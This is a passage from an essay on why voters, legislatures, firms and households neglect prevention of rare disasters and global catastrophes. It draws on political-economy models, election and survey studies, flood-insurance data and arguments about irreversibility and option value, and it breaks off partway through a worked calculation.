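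Officials in this model already know the odds, so an accurate briefing, which should be enough to correct a bias, would not change what they do. It would help to let voters see the preventive work itself, or to give the job to an unelected agency with no other task. But the agency's successes would be just as hard to see, and elected politicians would usually still set its budget. *The Curse of Intangibility*, a work in progress by Todd Cherry and a co-author, suggests dedicated budgets for prevention, which would make it harder to move the money to more visible projects.

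### When spending looks self-serving

Making prevention spending visible may not help if voters distrust the politicians who control it. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models politicians whose motives are hidden from voters. The voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend less on disaster prevention than is good for the public, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

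A simple example, which is not Gailmard and Patty's own, shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 of every 100 mayors are honest and 20 skim money from public works. Voters can see what a mayor spends on flood defences, but not whether the mayor is honest or how much the defences should cost. Everyone expects honest mayors to spend little. Ten of the dishonest mayors can't resist a large project, and the other ten spend little to avoid suspicion.

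Of the 100 mayors, 90 spend little on prevention, and 80 of those 90 (89%) are honest. An untried challenger has only an 80% chance of being honest, so voters re-elect mayors who spend little. When voters see high spending, they conclude that the mayor is dishonest and choose the challenger. Honest mayors who want to stay in office therefore spend little, as everyone expected, and the town stays underprotected.

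Voters know that the defences are too weak, but replacing a mayor who spends little would not fix them, because the next mayor would face the same incentives. Voters could promise to reward high spending, but the promise would be hard to keep, because by election day the money has been spent and voters care about past spending only as evidence about who should hold office next.

The mechanism may be stronger for unprecedented risks. A town that has flooded before can compare the price of a levee with the damage from the last flood. Nobody can make that comparison for an engineered pandemic, so it is harder to tell whether a prevention budget is inflated.

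Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to this kind of incentive. In Andrews, Delton and Kline's *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), players acting as citizens contributed money to prevent a simulated disaster. A leader knew the true cost and could exaggerate it. Citizens trusted the leader less and contributed less when the leader could profit from excess contributions. The experiment had only thirty students, in groups of five, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, and did not include an election.

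Talbot Andrews told UConn Today about a small-town mayor in Oklahoma who asked for disaster prevention funds with few details, promised to set up a task force later, and embezzled four million dollars. Andrews suspects that voters would trust politicians more if they committed the money to a specific plan in advance. This remedy fits Gailmard and Patty's model because it makes prevention spending less useful to a dishonest politician.

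Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters' distrust of government is the main problem. Their surveys found that most Americans who distrust government still support prevention. They suggest that voters rarely hear about prevention spending, and that officials underestimate how much voters want it. If so, politicians should publicize what they spend, whereas in the example of the mayors, publicity without proof of honesty would lose them votes. The surveys don't show which view is right, because people can favour prevention in general and still suspect a particular mayor who asks for a lot of money.

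### Judging a precaution afterwards

Voters may not credit a government for a precaution that works, even if they consider the government honest. *A Model of Crisis Management* (Li and Zhou, 2020) describes a government that knows a threat is severe but cannot convince its citizens. A mild threat always ends well, while a severe one may or may not, depending on the response. Citizens see the outcome, revise their beliefs about the threat, and then judge whether the response was right.

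Suppose a strong response contains a severe threat 90% of the time, and a weak response does so 20% of the time. If a bad outcome costs citizens 1 unit and the strong response costs them 0.35, the strong response is worthwhile when the chance that the threat is severe is at least

0.35 ÷ (0.9 − 0.2) = 50%

Citizens who put that chance at 51% support the strong response beforehand. If all goes well, they become slightly less worried:

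(0.51 × 0.9) ÷ (0.51 × 0.9 + 0.49) ≈ 48%

Voters now think the strong response was a waste. They would approve of it only if it failed, which happens 10% of the time, and they would approve of a weak response if it succeeded, which happens 20% of the time. A government that wants approval will therefore choose the weak response, even though it knows the threat is severe.

This model involves more bias than the others, since citizens judge a decision by information they received only later, but something like it seems to happen. Li and Zhou note that Americans ridiculed President Gerald Ford for his 1976 campaign against a new influenza that turned out to be less deadly than expected, but did not fault Woodrow Wilson for failing to control the influenza of 1918.

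In the model, a government can escape the dilemma if another country later faces the same threat, responds weakly and suffers for it, because the comparison shows that the government's own strong response was necessary. This works for an epidemic that some countries contain and others don't, but not for a catastrophe that reaches every country as soon as one fails to stop it.

Invisible success does not always lead to too little prevention. *To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) gives the example of a floodgate. Nobody may ever learn whether a flood was coming if the gate holds back all the water, but everyone can see that the gate was necessary if a harmless amount gets past.

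In their model, voters who care only about whether the policy looks right punish an incumbent who does nothing before a disaster, or who pays for a precaution that later proves unnecessary. Let p be the probability that disaster will strike without action, and y the probability that voters never find out whether action was necessary. Doing nothing costs the incumbent the election with probability p, and acting does so with probability (1 − p)(1 − y). The incumbent therefore acts when

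p > (1 − y) ÷ (2 − y)

If voters always find out whether a precaution was justified, the incumbent acts only when disaster is more likely than not. If they never find out, the incumbent acts against almost any risk, because voters assume that the precaution was justified. The opposite happens to Li and Zhou's government, because citizens in their model infer nothing from the decision to act. Li and Zhou find that their main result holds without this assumption, except in an extreme case.

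Fishman and Klunover also find that more sophisticated voters can get worse policy. In their model, competent incumbents know the actual risk, while incompetent ones know only its average. If voters also try to judge competence, all incumbents make the same choice, to act or not, whatever the risk. Incompetent incumbents always make the same choice because they can't tell when the risk is higher or lower. If competent incumbents sometimes chose differently, the usual choice would become a sign of incompetence and no incumbent would make it, so competent incumbents ignore what they know. Publishing expert estimates of the risk before the decision might help, since the incumbent's information would then no longer be private.

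### Penalties smaller than the harm

Firms can lose only what they have, as officials can. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm.

expected harm = $10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion a year

expected liability = $10 billion ÷ 10,000 = $1 million a year

The firm bears a thousandth of the expected harm. A safety measure that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million a year in expected harm, but would save the firm only $500,000 a year. A firm that cares only about money won't buy it. Wiener described this underdeterrence, and it arises even if the firm knows the risk exactly.

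Economists call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that such parties take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it would never have to pay for most of them. Under this model, firms with fewer assets should take less care, which an explanation based on bias gives no particular reason to expect.

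The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, so care only reduces the chance of having to pay. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If proper care costs $800,000 a year and halves the risk in the example, it saves the firm $500,000 in expected payments under strict liability, which is less than it costs. Under negligence, it saves the full $1 million, so the firm takes care. The firm would not spend $50 million under either rule.

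Shavell considers several remedies, and most of them look weaker at the scale of a global catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would make the firm pay for the expected harm, at a fair premium of $1 billion a year. But an insurer without the $10 trillion needed to honour the policy would be judgment proof too. Insurance can also make the firm less careful if the insurer cannot check what the firm does. Requiring firms to hold assets equal to the possible harm would in effect ban the activity in this case, even for firms that could afford the expected harm. Extending liability to parent companies or shareholders helps only if they have enough money and can control the firm.

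Criminal penalties can deter people who have little money to lose, but only if courts still exist to impose them. If the catastrophe left no courts, the firm's expected liability would fall from $1 million to nothing. Its managers would still have a reason to be careful, since they might die too, but fear for their own lives would not make them account for the risk to everyone else.

Safety regulation avoids most of these problems because it applies before harm occurs. Its main weakness, as Shavell notes, is that the regulator has to know which rules to write. Firms also don't pay for the risk that remains, so too many may enter the business.

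Limited liability may also discourage people from thinking about rare events at all. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2018), in *Lack of preparation for rare events*, assume that people can process only so much information. People therefore prepare until the loss from bad decisions in each situation, multiplied by that situation's probability, is the same. If a crisis has a 0.1% chance of happening, they accept a loss from bad decisions 999 times as large in the crisis as in normal times. People in this model already know that they are unprepared, so more warnings would not help much. Their lack of preparation is not in itself a mistake, given their limited attention. But limited liability makes them prepare even less, which is inefficient, and making decision-makers bear more of the loss would help.

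### Costs at home and benefits everywhere

Bostrom and Posner both argued that global catastrophes are neglected partly because protection from them is a public good. Suppose the world has 100 equal countries, and a $10 billion programme would reduce expected harm by $100 billion. A country that pays for it alone spends $10 billion and gains $1 billion. If all the countries share the cost, each spends $100 million and gains the same $1 billion. Every country would want the programme but would prefer that others pay for it.

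This model assumes that each government cares only about its own citizens. It predicts that governments will do more about local floods than about global dangers, even when both threaten their citizens equally and voters understand both perfectly. It also predicts that large countries will pay more than their share. If a programme would prevent $100 billion of harm worldwide, a country that would suffer 20% of that harm gains $20 billion. It would fund the programme alone if it had to, provided the cost was below $20 billion, and other countries would benefit for free.

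Countries could agree to share the cost of prevention, but how many need to join depends on the danger. One rich country could pay to find and deflect an asteroid. Preventing an engineered pandemic is harder because a single country with careless laboratories could start one despite every other country's precautions.

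## What voters, householders and legislatures do around real disasters

The models predict that politicians will gain few votes from prevention, and American election results seem to fit this. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the vote in almost every US county at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party won more votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not detectably more where it had spent more on prevention.

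Federal spending was just as lopsided, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on prevention between 1985 and 2004, at 2008 prices. For every dollar of relief, the government spent 28 cents on prevention before the 1988 election but only 5 cents before the 2004 election. Most of the 5 cents went to fire departments, largely to prepare for terrorism. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told the researchers that the shift was partly a response to the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, after which critics attacked the government mainly for failing to help the victims.

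### Votes for relief and the value of prevention

Disaster spending and votes could be correlated for many reasons. A county on a hurricane coast may get a lot of relief and also favour one party for reasons unrelated to storms. Healy and Malhotra therefore use a regression that compares each county with itself over time. They test whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when disaster spending there was higher than usual, after subtracting swings that affected the whole country. They also adjust for disaster damage and for the party's share of the county's vote at the previous election.

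By this estimate, raising a county's disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election increases the president's party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points. Nationally, one extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief. The estimated effects of prevention spending on the vote are close to zero, and most are slightly negative.

The main reason for caution is that governments don't hand out relief at random. Each extra percentage point of the vote that a county had given the president's party was associated with 1.8% more relief. The regression adjusts for the previous vote, which should remove much of this problem. But if a White House sends money to places where its support is already growing, the estimated effect of relief on votes will include some of that growth. Prevention spending did not follow votes in this way.

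Healy and Malhotra also estimated what prevention is worth. A 1% increase in prevention spending over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. The saving per dollar in a single cycle is therefore

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

A levee goes on working after that, but later benefits count for less. At an interest rate of 4% a year, and if the works lose 6% of their value a year, each four-year cycle's benefit is worth about a third less than the one before. The total is

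$7.37 ÷ ((1.04 × 1.06)⁴ − 1) ≈ $15

The standard error of that estimate implies that the saving in one cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average over past projects, so the next dollar would save less if the government built the most useful ones first. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports expert estimates of $4 to $15. Even $1.60 would be a good return, so the case for more prevention does not depend on the exact number.

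### Five explanations

Healy and Malhotra considered five reasons why voters might reward relief and ignore prevention, and tested four of them.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relief often goes straight to individuals, while prevention pays for shared works such as levees | Separate direct payments from other relief | Voters rewarded only direct payments |
| Voters rarely see prevention or hear about it in the news | Look for a reward for the largest projects | No reward |
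| The benefits arrive under a later president, who gets the credit | Look only at projects that started and finished in one presidential term | No reward |
| Voters can't tell how bad a disaster would have been without the precaution | None | – |
| Voters care only about immediate benefits | Compare spending in the last year before an election with spending over three years | Similar results |

The best-supported explanation is that voters reward payments made directly to them. Farmers who got money for lost crops seem to have rewarded the president's party, but voters in towns where the government paid to clear debris did not. The data can't show whether voters would also reward prevention if it came as a cheque, such as a grant to raise a house above flood level, because only 0.4% of prevention spending went to individuals.

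Two of the other tests are narrower than the explanations they address. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, and an expensive project is not necessarily well known. Their test of short-sightedness shows that voters did not favour last-minute spending, but not that voters care about damage twenty years away. The untested explanation is closest to the formal models, in which a term without a disaster looks much the same whether or not the incumbent was careful.

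Voters may reward prevention they can see. In the late 1990s, a FEMA programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and worked directly with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties than in others. FEMA chose the communities, so something else about them may explain the difference. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where the programme's work helped to limit the damage.

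### Surveys that point the other way

Americans say they want prevention more than relief. Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, 20% said the reverse, and the rest chose "other". Majorities of Republicans and of Trump voters also put prevention first.

People might give this answer because it sounds responsible, so the researchers tried to find out whether it was sincere. Before mentioning prevention or relief, they asked people to write down whatever came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% mentioned prevention and 33% mentioned relief. Those who mentioned prevention were more likely to favour it later in the survey.

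In a second check, counterarguments had only a modest effect on support for putting either prevention or relief first. Half the participants read nine reasons for putting prevention first and rated their agreement with doing so, then did the same with ten reasons for putting relief first. The other half started with relief. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the case for it and 0.72 among people who had read both cases. For relief, the averages were 0.61 and 0.55.

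Average agreement was above the midpoint of the scale both for putting prevention ahead of relief and for putting relief ahead of prevention, even though the two positions contradict each other. Some people were probably agreeing with whatever they had just read. This would inflate support for both positions, so the gap between them is better evidence than the level of support for either.

The most direct challenge to Healy and Malhotra is an experiment in which respondents imagined a governor running for re-election. The governor had either raised spending on prevention or relief, paying for it with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes, or had left spending unchanged to avoid those costs. Raising prevention spending gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as raising relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention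 and 1.5 for relief.

Hypothetical governors don't spend real money, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. They found 12 statewide measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and nine passed (82%). Over a similar period, voters approved 75% of all measures that legislatures referred to general elections, a rate at which about eight of the 11 would have passed. This is good evidence that voters don't reject prevention, but not that they favor it over other measures.

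One of the 12 was California's Proposition 1E, which raised $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006. Gilens and colleagues use it as evidence that surveys predict votes, since 59.6% of likely voters with an opinion supported it in the last poll and it won 64.3% of the vote. Healy and Malhotra use the same vote to argue that it takes a disaster to prompt prevention. State officials had published a report on California's flood danger in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina, which supporters cited in their ballot argument. Both readings seem right. Californians were willing to pay for levees, even in Los Angeles County, which would gain little, but the measure might not have reached the ballot without Katrina.

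### Half of an imaginary budget

For *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median person gave 48% to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly less than half, and they set out to explain why voters resist long-term spending. Gilens and colleagues see the same result as support for prevention, noting that the share is far larger than what the government actually spends.

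The second reading is more relevant to whether voters are the obstacle. A government that followed the median respondent would spend almost as much on preparation as on relief, whereas the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparation between 1985 and 2010. But a person who knows little about either option may split the money evenly, so 48% may not reflect a strong opinion.

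Bechtel and Mannino's second question suggests that many people have only rough opinions about disaster protection. They described a dam that would save $20 million whenever a river flooded, about once in ten years, and told different people that it would cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. The expected saving is $2 million a year, so the cheapest dam pays for itself in one year and the most expensive in seven. Most people leaned towards building the dam, but the price barely affected how strongly they supported it. Average support was about 6.8 out of 10 for the cheapest dam and 6.3 for the most expensive.

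Information made some difference. People who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more to preparation than people who had not read this. Personal experience of disasters did not predict support for preparation, whether Bechtel and Mannino asked people about it or looked up damage and injuries where they lived. This counts against the idea that people back prevention once they have suffered from its absence. Victims may learn that floods are dangerous without learning that prevention is cheaper than rebuilding.

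### How both results can be true

In the surveys, researchers tell people what a governor spent before asking what they want, but most voters in real elections have not been told. If voters seldom hear about prevention, they can favour it in a survey and still fail to reward it at the polls.

Some rough arithmetic shows how seldom they would have to hear about it. In the experiment, prevention was worth 3.3 times as much to a governor as relief. In the election data, even at the top of the 95% range, it was worth only about 15% as much. If the only difference is what voters know, then

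0.15 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 5%

so for every 100 voters who hear about relief spending, at most about five can hear about prevention. That is possible, since relief follows events that fill the news, while a drainage project may get one story in a local paper. But neither study measured what voters had heard, and the experiment did not specify how much the governor spent, so the comparison is loose.

There is another way to reconcile them. Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward relief only when it comes as direct payments, and nobody in the governor experiment got a payment. People may think prevention is the better policy and still feel grateful to a government that helped them rebuild. In that case, publicizing prevention would win politicians some votes, but relief would still win them votes too. A field experiment could help settle this by telling randomly chosen voters, before a real election,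 what the incumbent had spent on prevention.

In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, argues that officials are wrong to assume voters will punish them for spending on prevention, as long as the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain it. This advice is timely because state and local governments now pay more of the cost of disasters after cuts to federal programmes. But the conditions are demanding, and a mayor whom voters suspect of corruption may not be able to meet them.

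### What legislators think voters want

Politicians respond to what they believe voters want, and they may misjudge it. Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor studied state legislators and voters in 2022. Gilens and colleagues report that the legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Voters who saw figures for their own state's spending, the national average and past damage wanted about six times as much spending on both relief and prevention.

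People who ask for six times as much of everything have not had to choose, so their requests probably exaggerate what they would pay for. Even so, the requests suggest that voters care about more than relief. One possible reason legislators get this wrong is that they listen to whoever contacts them. After a flood, the owners of ruined houses call their representative, but people whose houses stayed dry because of a levee have no reason to call.

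Correcting the mistake might not be enough. The 2035 Initiative brief, which summarizes the same study, says that legislators respond to what they think voters want but are still more willing to spend on relief than on preparation. They may have their own reasons, such as enjoying announcing help for victims or doubting that a project will work.

The brief also says that information about a state's past disaster costs can persuade voters to support preparation, even without a forecast of future damage. This could help with floods and wildfires, but not with an engineered pandemic, which has no past costs to publish.

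### How long householders stay worried

Whatever voters tell researchers, few householders spend their own money on flood insurance. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, a paper on how people decide whether to protect themselves, cites an official estimate that only 17% of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance.

Insurance records also show how long a flood affects behaviour. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched American policies from 1990 to 2007 with large floods that led to a presidential disaster declaration. In flooded communities, the number of policies per person rose by up to 9% and then fell steadily. After nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The same rise and fall occurred when a community flooded a second time.

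The 9% is a relative increase from the year before the flood, according to a summary of the study (LSE, 2014). If 17% of households had insurance, a 9% rise would bring the share to about 18.5%. Even after a disaster that brings in federal aid, only a small share of the uninsured buy insurance.

Price doesn't explain the pattern of insurance purchases, since the government sets premiums by national flood zone and does not raise them for a house that has flooded. New information doesn't explain it well either. Most communities had decades of flood records and detailed maps, so one more flood should have changed a well-informed estimate of the risk only slightly. When Gallagher simulated householders who took full account of floods since 1958, their estimates did not follow the pattern of purchases. A model in which people give more weight to recent floods fitted the purchases better.

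Television seems to matter too. In communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, purchases rose a third as much as in the flooded community. The increase did not depend on how far away the flood was or whether the two places had similar flood histories. People apparently responded to seeing a flood on the local news without considering how much it implied about their own risk.

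Gallagher could not tell how much of the decline was due to forgetting. People also move away, and newcomers may know nothing about the last flood. Purchases returned to normal faster in growing communities, which suggests that migration plays a part. Reminders might help people who forget, but newcomers need the information for the first time. Insurance policies that last several years or renew automatically could keep people insured after their worry has passed.

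Evidence from much earlier periods suggests that the memory of a flood can last about as long as the people who saw it. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 settlements founded in what is now the Czech Republic over nine centuries that included seven extreme floods. For about 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground. In the next 25 years, they again built about as close to the water as before the flood.

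The researchers think caution faded as eyewitnesses died, but people may have remembered the danger and accepted it, because they needed water every day and faced a great flood only once in several generations. Safe land also became scarce as the population grew. The memory theory doesn't easily explain why the move to higher ground was larger in the comparison area than in the Vltava region, where repeated floods were the greater danger and memories should have been strongest. Settlements in the comparison area had stood much lower before the floods, so they had more room to move up. That may explain the difference, but it does not prove that memory caused the moves.

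The decline was much faster in New Orleans. In late 2006, a year after Katrina, 30% of residents ranked repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, according to Healy and Malhotra, only 2% of voters there called hurricane protection their top concern. Some of the drop comes from the change in the question, since an issue is more likely to be in someone's top two than to be their first choice. Some may also have been reasonable, because crews had been working on the levees in the meantime.

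### Disasters and legislation

Brief public concern can have lasting effects if legislatures act on it, because a law stays in force after voters lose interest. Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that moves an issue up the political agenda. Hurricane Katrina was one, and in 2006 Congress reorganized FEMA and provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control.

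Healy and Malhotra found that, across all US counties, relief spending rose with disaster damage but prevention spending did not rise significantly. The political scientist Thomas Birkland partly explains why in *After Disaster* (1997). He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and argued that an event influences policy more when an organized group is ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers had pressed for earthquake safety for years and could bring proposals to Congress after each earthquake. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and debate after them centred on relief.

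Interest in a disaster can also fade before the laws and budgets it prompted are carried out. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a programme to improve the city's levees. It depended on forty years of funding from politicians who had less and less reason to think about Betsy. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

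Individual legislators may change for longer. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, found that members of Congress whose districts had been hit by a hurricane were more likely to support bills for stricter environmental regulation in the following year, and that the change persisted. The change lost them votes at later elections and occurred mainly among members with safe seats. This result differs from that of the governor experiment. But environmental regulation divides the parties far more than flood defences do, and it imposes costs on voters who may see no local benefit, so the finding may be weak evidence about prevention in general.

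The size of a disaster doesn't reliably predict how governments will respond. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, and the next year Congress passed a major oil pollution law that required new tankers to have double hulls. The *Deepwater Horizon* spill of 2010 was many times larger, but Congress passed no comparable law on the safety of offshore drilling, and the agencies that regulate drilling made most of the changes. *Policy Shock* (2017), which Jonathan Wiener edited with Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear and Kimberly Krawiec, compares how governments responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, and finds that their responses varied widely.

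Countries also draw different lessons from the same event. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors and passed a law to close the rest, while France kept most of its electricity supply nuclear. Neither country had suffered the accident, but they differed in how strong their anti-nuclear movements were and how much they depended on nuclear power. A disaster can force a government to consider a risk without making it clear what to do, and at least one of the two governments probably drew the wrong lesson.

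### Alarm that grows by repetition

Public alarm can also grow when there has been little or no harm. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe a self-reinforcing process they call an *availability cascade*. When people talk about a danger, it comes to mind more easily and so seems more likely, which leads more people to talk about it. This can happen even when everyone involved is being reasonable.

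One part is informational. People who know little about a risk sensibly take other people's views as evidence. Suppose residents of a town wonder whether their water is safe, and each has a private hint that is right two times in three. The first two people to speak both have hints of danger and say so. The third has a hint that the water is safe, but two hints outweigh one, so the third also says it is dangerous. Everyone after that faces the same choice and does the same. Hundreds of people may now agree on the strength of two hints. If the water is safe, the chance that the first two hints are both wrong is

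1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

or about 11%, so false alarms of this kind would be fairly common. The same mechanism can also produce false reassurance, if the water is dangerous and the first two hints suggest that it is safe.

The other part concerns reputation. Once a view seems dominant, people who doubt it may keep quiet or pretend to agree to avoid looking callous, which makes the view look even more widely held. Kuran and Sunstein use the term *availability entrepreneurs* for activists, companies and officials who try to start cascades by drawing attention to particular events. They don't treat this as always harmful, since a campaign can overcome long-standing public indifference to a serious problem.

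Their main concern, though, is excessive alarm. They cite the scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, as one example of a costly mistake. They propose shielding civil servants from sudden public pressure, requiring more cost-benefit analysis and peer review, and giving the public an official source of information about risks. These safeguards might prevent panics over small dangers, but they could also slow the response to a large, unprecedented danger, where cost-benefit analysis is weakest.

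Cascades complicate the claim that attention depends on remembered disasters. They usually start with a striking event, but that event can be a report or a warning, and alarm can spread without a confirmed victim. An unprecedented danger could therefore get a lot of attention, or even too much, if enough people talked about it. That would depend partly on who spoke first and how vividly, which has little to do with the size of the risk.

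### From floods to events that have never happened

Floods, hurricanes, oil spills and epidemics all recur, so applying these findings to a catastrophe that has never happened is an inference. Some findings are easier to extend than others.

Prevention may not compete with relief when a catastrophe would kill most people. Politicians can gain votes from hurricane relief because most voters survive and the government can still pay for it. After such a catastrophe, there might be no government to send relief and no election at which to reward it. Prevention would instead compete with schools, healthcare and tax cuts. The 69% of Americans who prefer prevention to relief were not choosing between prevention and any of these.

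The finding that concern fades after a disaster is also hard to extend to dangers that have never struck. Gallagher's householders and Fanta's settlers became cautious after a flood, then grew less cautious over time. Public concern about a danger that has never struck might stay low throughout, or it might rise and fall with warnings and news stories, as it did in towns that saw a flood on television but were not flooded themselves.

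COVID-19 is the closest of these cases to a global catastrophe. In the 2021 survey by Gilens and colleagues, taken in the middle of the pandemic, majorities even of Trump voters, Republicans and people who distrusted government said that the government should have spent more beforehand to prepare for such a pandemic. By 2023, support for more spending on disaster prevention in general was still high, but it had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice as much as support for relief. The survey cannot show how many of the same people would have asked for that spending in 2019, before the pandemic.

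## Why policy cannot rely on trial and error against a global catastrophe

COVID-19 killed millions of people, but almost everyone survived and could debate what governments should have done. Countries had tried different responses, so researchers could compare the results, and planners can use them to prepare for the next pandemic. Policy usually improves through this kind of trial and error. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) ranks trial and error among the most effective decision-making methods people have devised, and counts science, markets and democracy as forms of it.

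Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, explain that complex decisions need trial and error because even the best analysis beforehand leaves so much uncertain that people will make mistakes, and they improve by noticing them. But this only works if people survive the error, get further chances to apply the lesson, notice the harm reasonably soon and can trace it to a cause.

### Aviation, medicines and a global catastrophe

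Aviation meets all four conditions. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage from the seabed, put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water, and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. The manufacturer redesigned the aircraft, and its competitors learned from the mistake too. Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that airlines also meticulously track failures that kill nobody, and that standardized aircraft designs help the lessons spread.

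Medicines meet the conditions less well, so regulators try to create those conditions. A company usually tests a new drug on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, and then often on thousands, so that an early mistake harms few. Trials can still miss rare harms. If a drug kills one user in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that it will kill none of the 3,000 people who take it in a trial. Harms are also hard to trace to a drug when they are common among people who don't take it. Doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects about four years after it went on sale, partly because the limb defects were so unusual. The painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, which many people have anyway, so doctors could not tell from any single case that the drug was responsible. It stayed on the market for five years, until a trial against a placebo revealed the danger.

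A global catastrophe could fail every condition for trial and error. It might leave no survivors, or too few to rebuild. Even if many people survived, they would have only one case to study, and it would be hard to tell from that which of a dozen precautions would have helped. The harm might also be slow to appear. Morone and Woodhouse point out that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. If something equally slow but far more harmful spread around the world, everyone might be exposed before anyone noticed the harm.

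Tracing the cause could be just as hard. Years after COVID-19 appeared, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether it came from animals or a laboratory. Controls on the wildlife trade would help prevent outbreaks that start in animals, while laboratory safety rules would help prevent those that start in labs. The survivors of a much worse pandemic might badly want to prevent another but not know which rules to write.

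### The price of a lesson

Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, and survivors could learn from a lesser catastrophe only after it had done enormous harm. Suppose a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and the survivors wrote rules that prevented another of the same size. Those rules would save about as many people as the first pandemic killed, but rules written before it could have saved both groups.

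The Comet crashes were a tragedy for 56 families, but their lessons have protected billions of passengers since. Trial and error works well when an error does little harm compared with the harm its lesson can later prevent. It therefore works gradually less well as errors get larger, with no abrupt change at extinction.

Wiener argued in a 2016 article that the inability to learn is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty. For example, experts might be equally unsure about a new sweetener and about a modified virus that spreads by itself through wild animals. Regulators could allow the sweetener in one country, watch for illness and withdraw it if necessary, but nobody could withdraw the virus. Regulators can therefore ask whether they would notice a mistake in time to undo it, instead of how uncertain they are.

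The inability to learn from experience justifies precaution only when there is also some chance of an enormous loss. People can't learn much from a unique event that does little harm either, but they don't need to.

Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) treats irreversibility and catastrophe as separate reasons for caution. Sunstein argues that when a harm may be irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should be willing to pay to keep open the option of preventing it while they learn more. He also argues that when a harm may be catastrophic, regulators should give special attention to the worst case, partly because people can fail to appreciate the expected loss from a catastrophe and politicians tend to delay when the costs of precaution come before the benefits. Wiener's *Risk Regulation and Future Learning* (2017) cites Sunstein's article for the view that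 irreversible harm may be a reason to act first and study afterwards.

As Sunstein acknowledges, "irreversible" is ambiguous, because in one sense every loss is irreversible. Nobody can bring back a person who died in a car crash, yet societies still learn about road safety by trial and error. Policy can rely on trial and error when later action can keep the total loss within bounds.

### What waiting is worth

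In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why people should hesitate before doing something they can't undo. If better information is on the way, keeping a choice open has a value of its own, called *option value*. For example, people who leave a valley wild this year can still dam it next year, but they can't get the wild valley back once they flood it. Option value exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

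Suppose a new technology earns society 5 units in each of two periods. There is also a 1% chance that it is dangerous, in which case deploying it causes a single loss of 1,000 units. Deploying it now is worth

5 + 5 − (1% × 1,000) = 0

Now suppose society waits for one period, and in that time researchers find out for certain whether the danger is real. There is a 99% chance that the technology turns out to be safe, and society can then deploy it and earn 5 in the second period. If it is dangerous, society leaves it alone and loses nothing. Waiting is worth

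99% × 5 = 4.95

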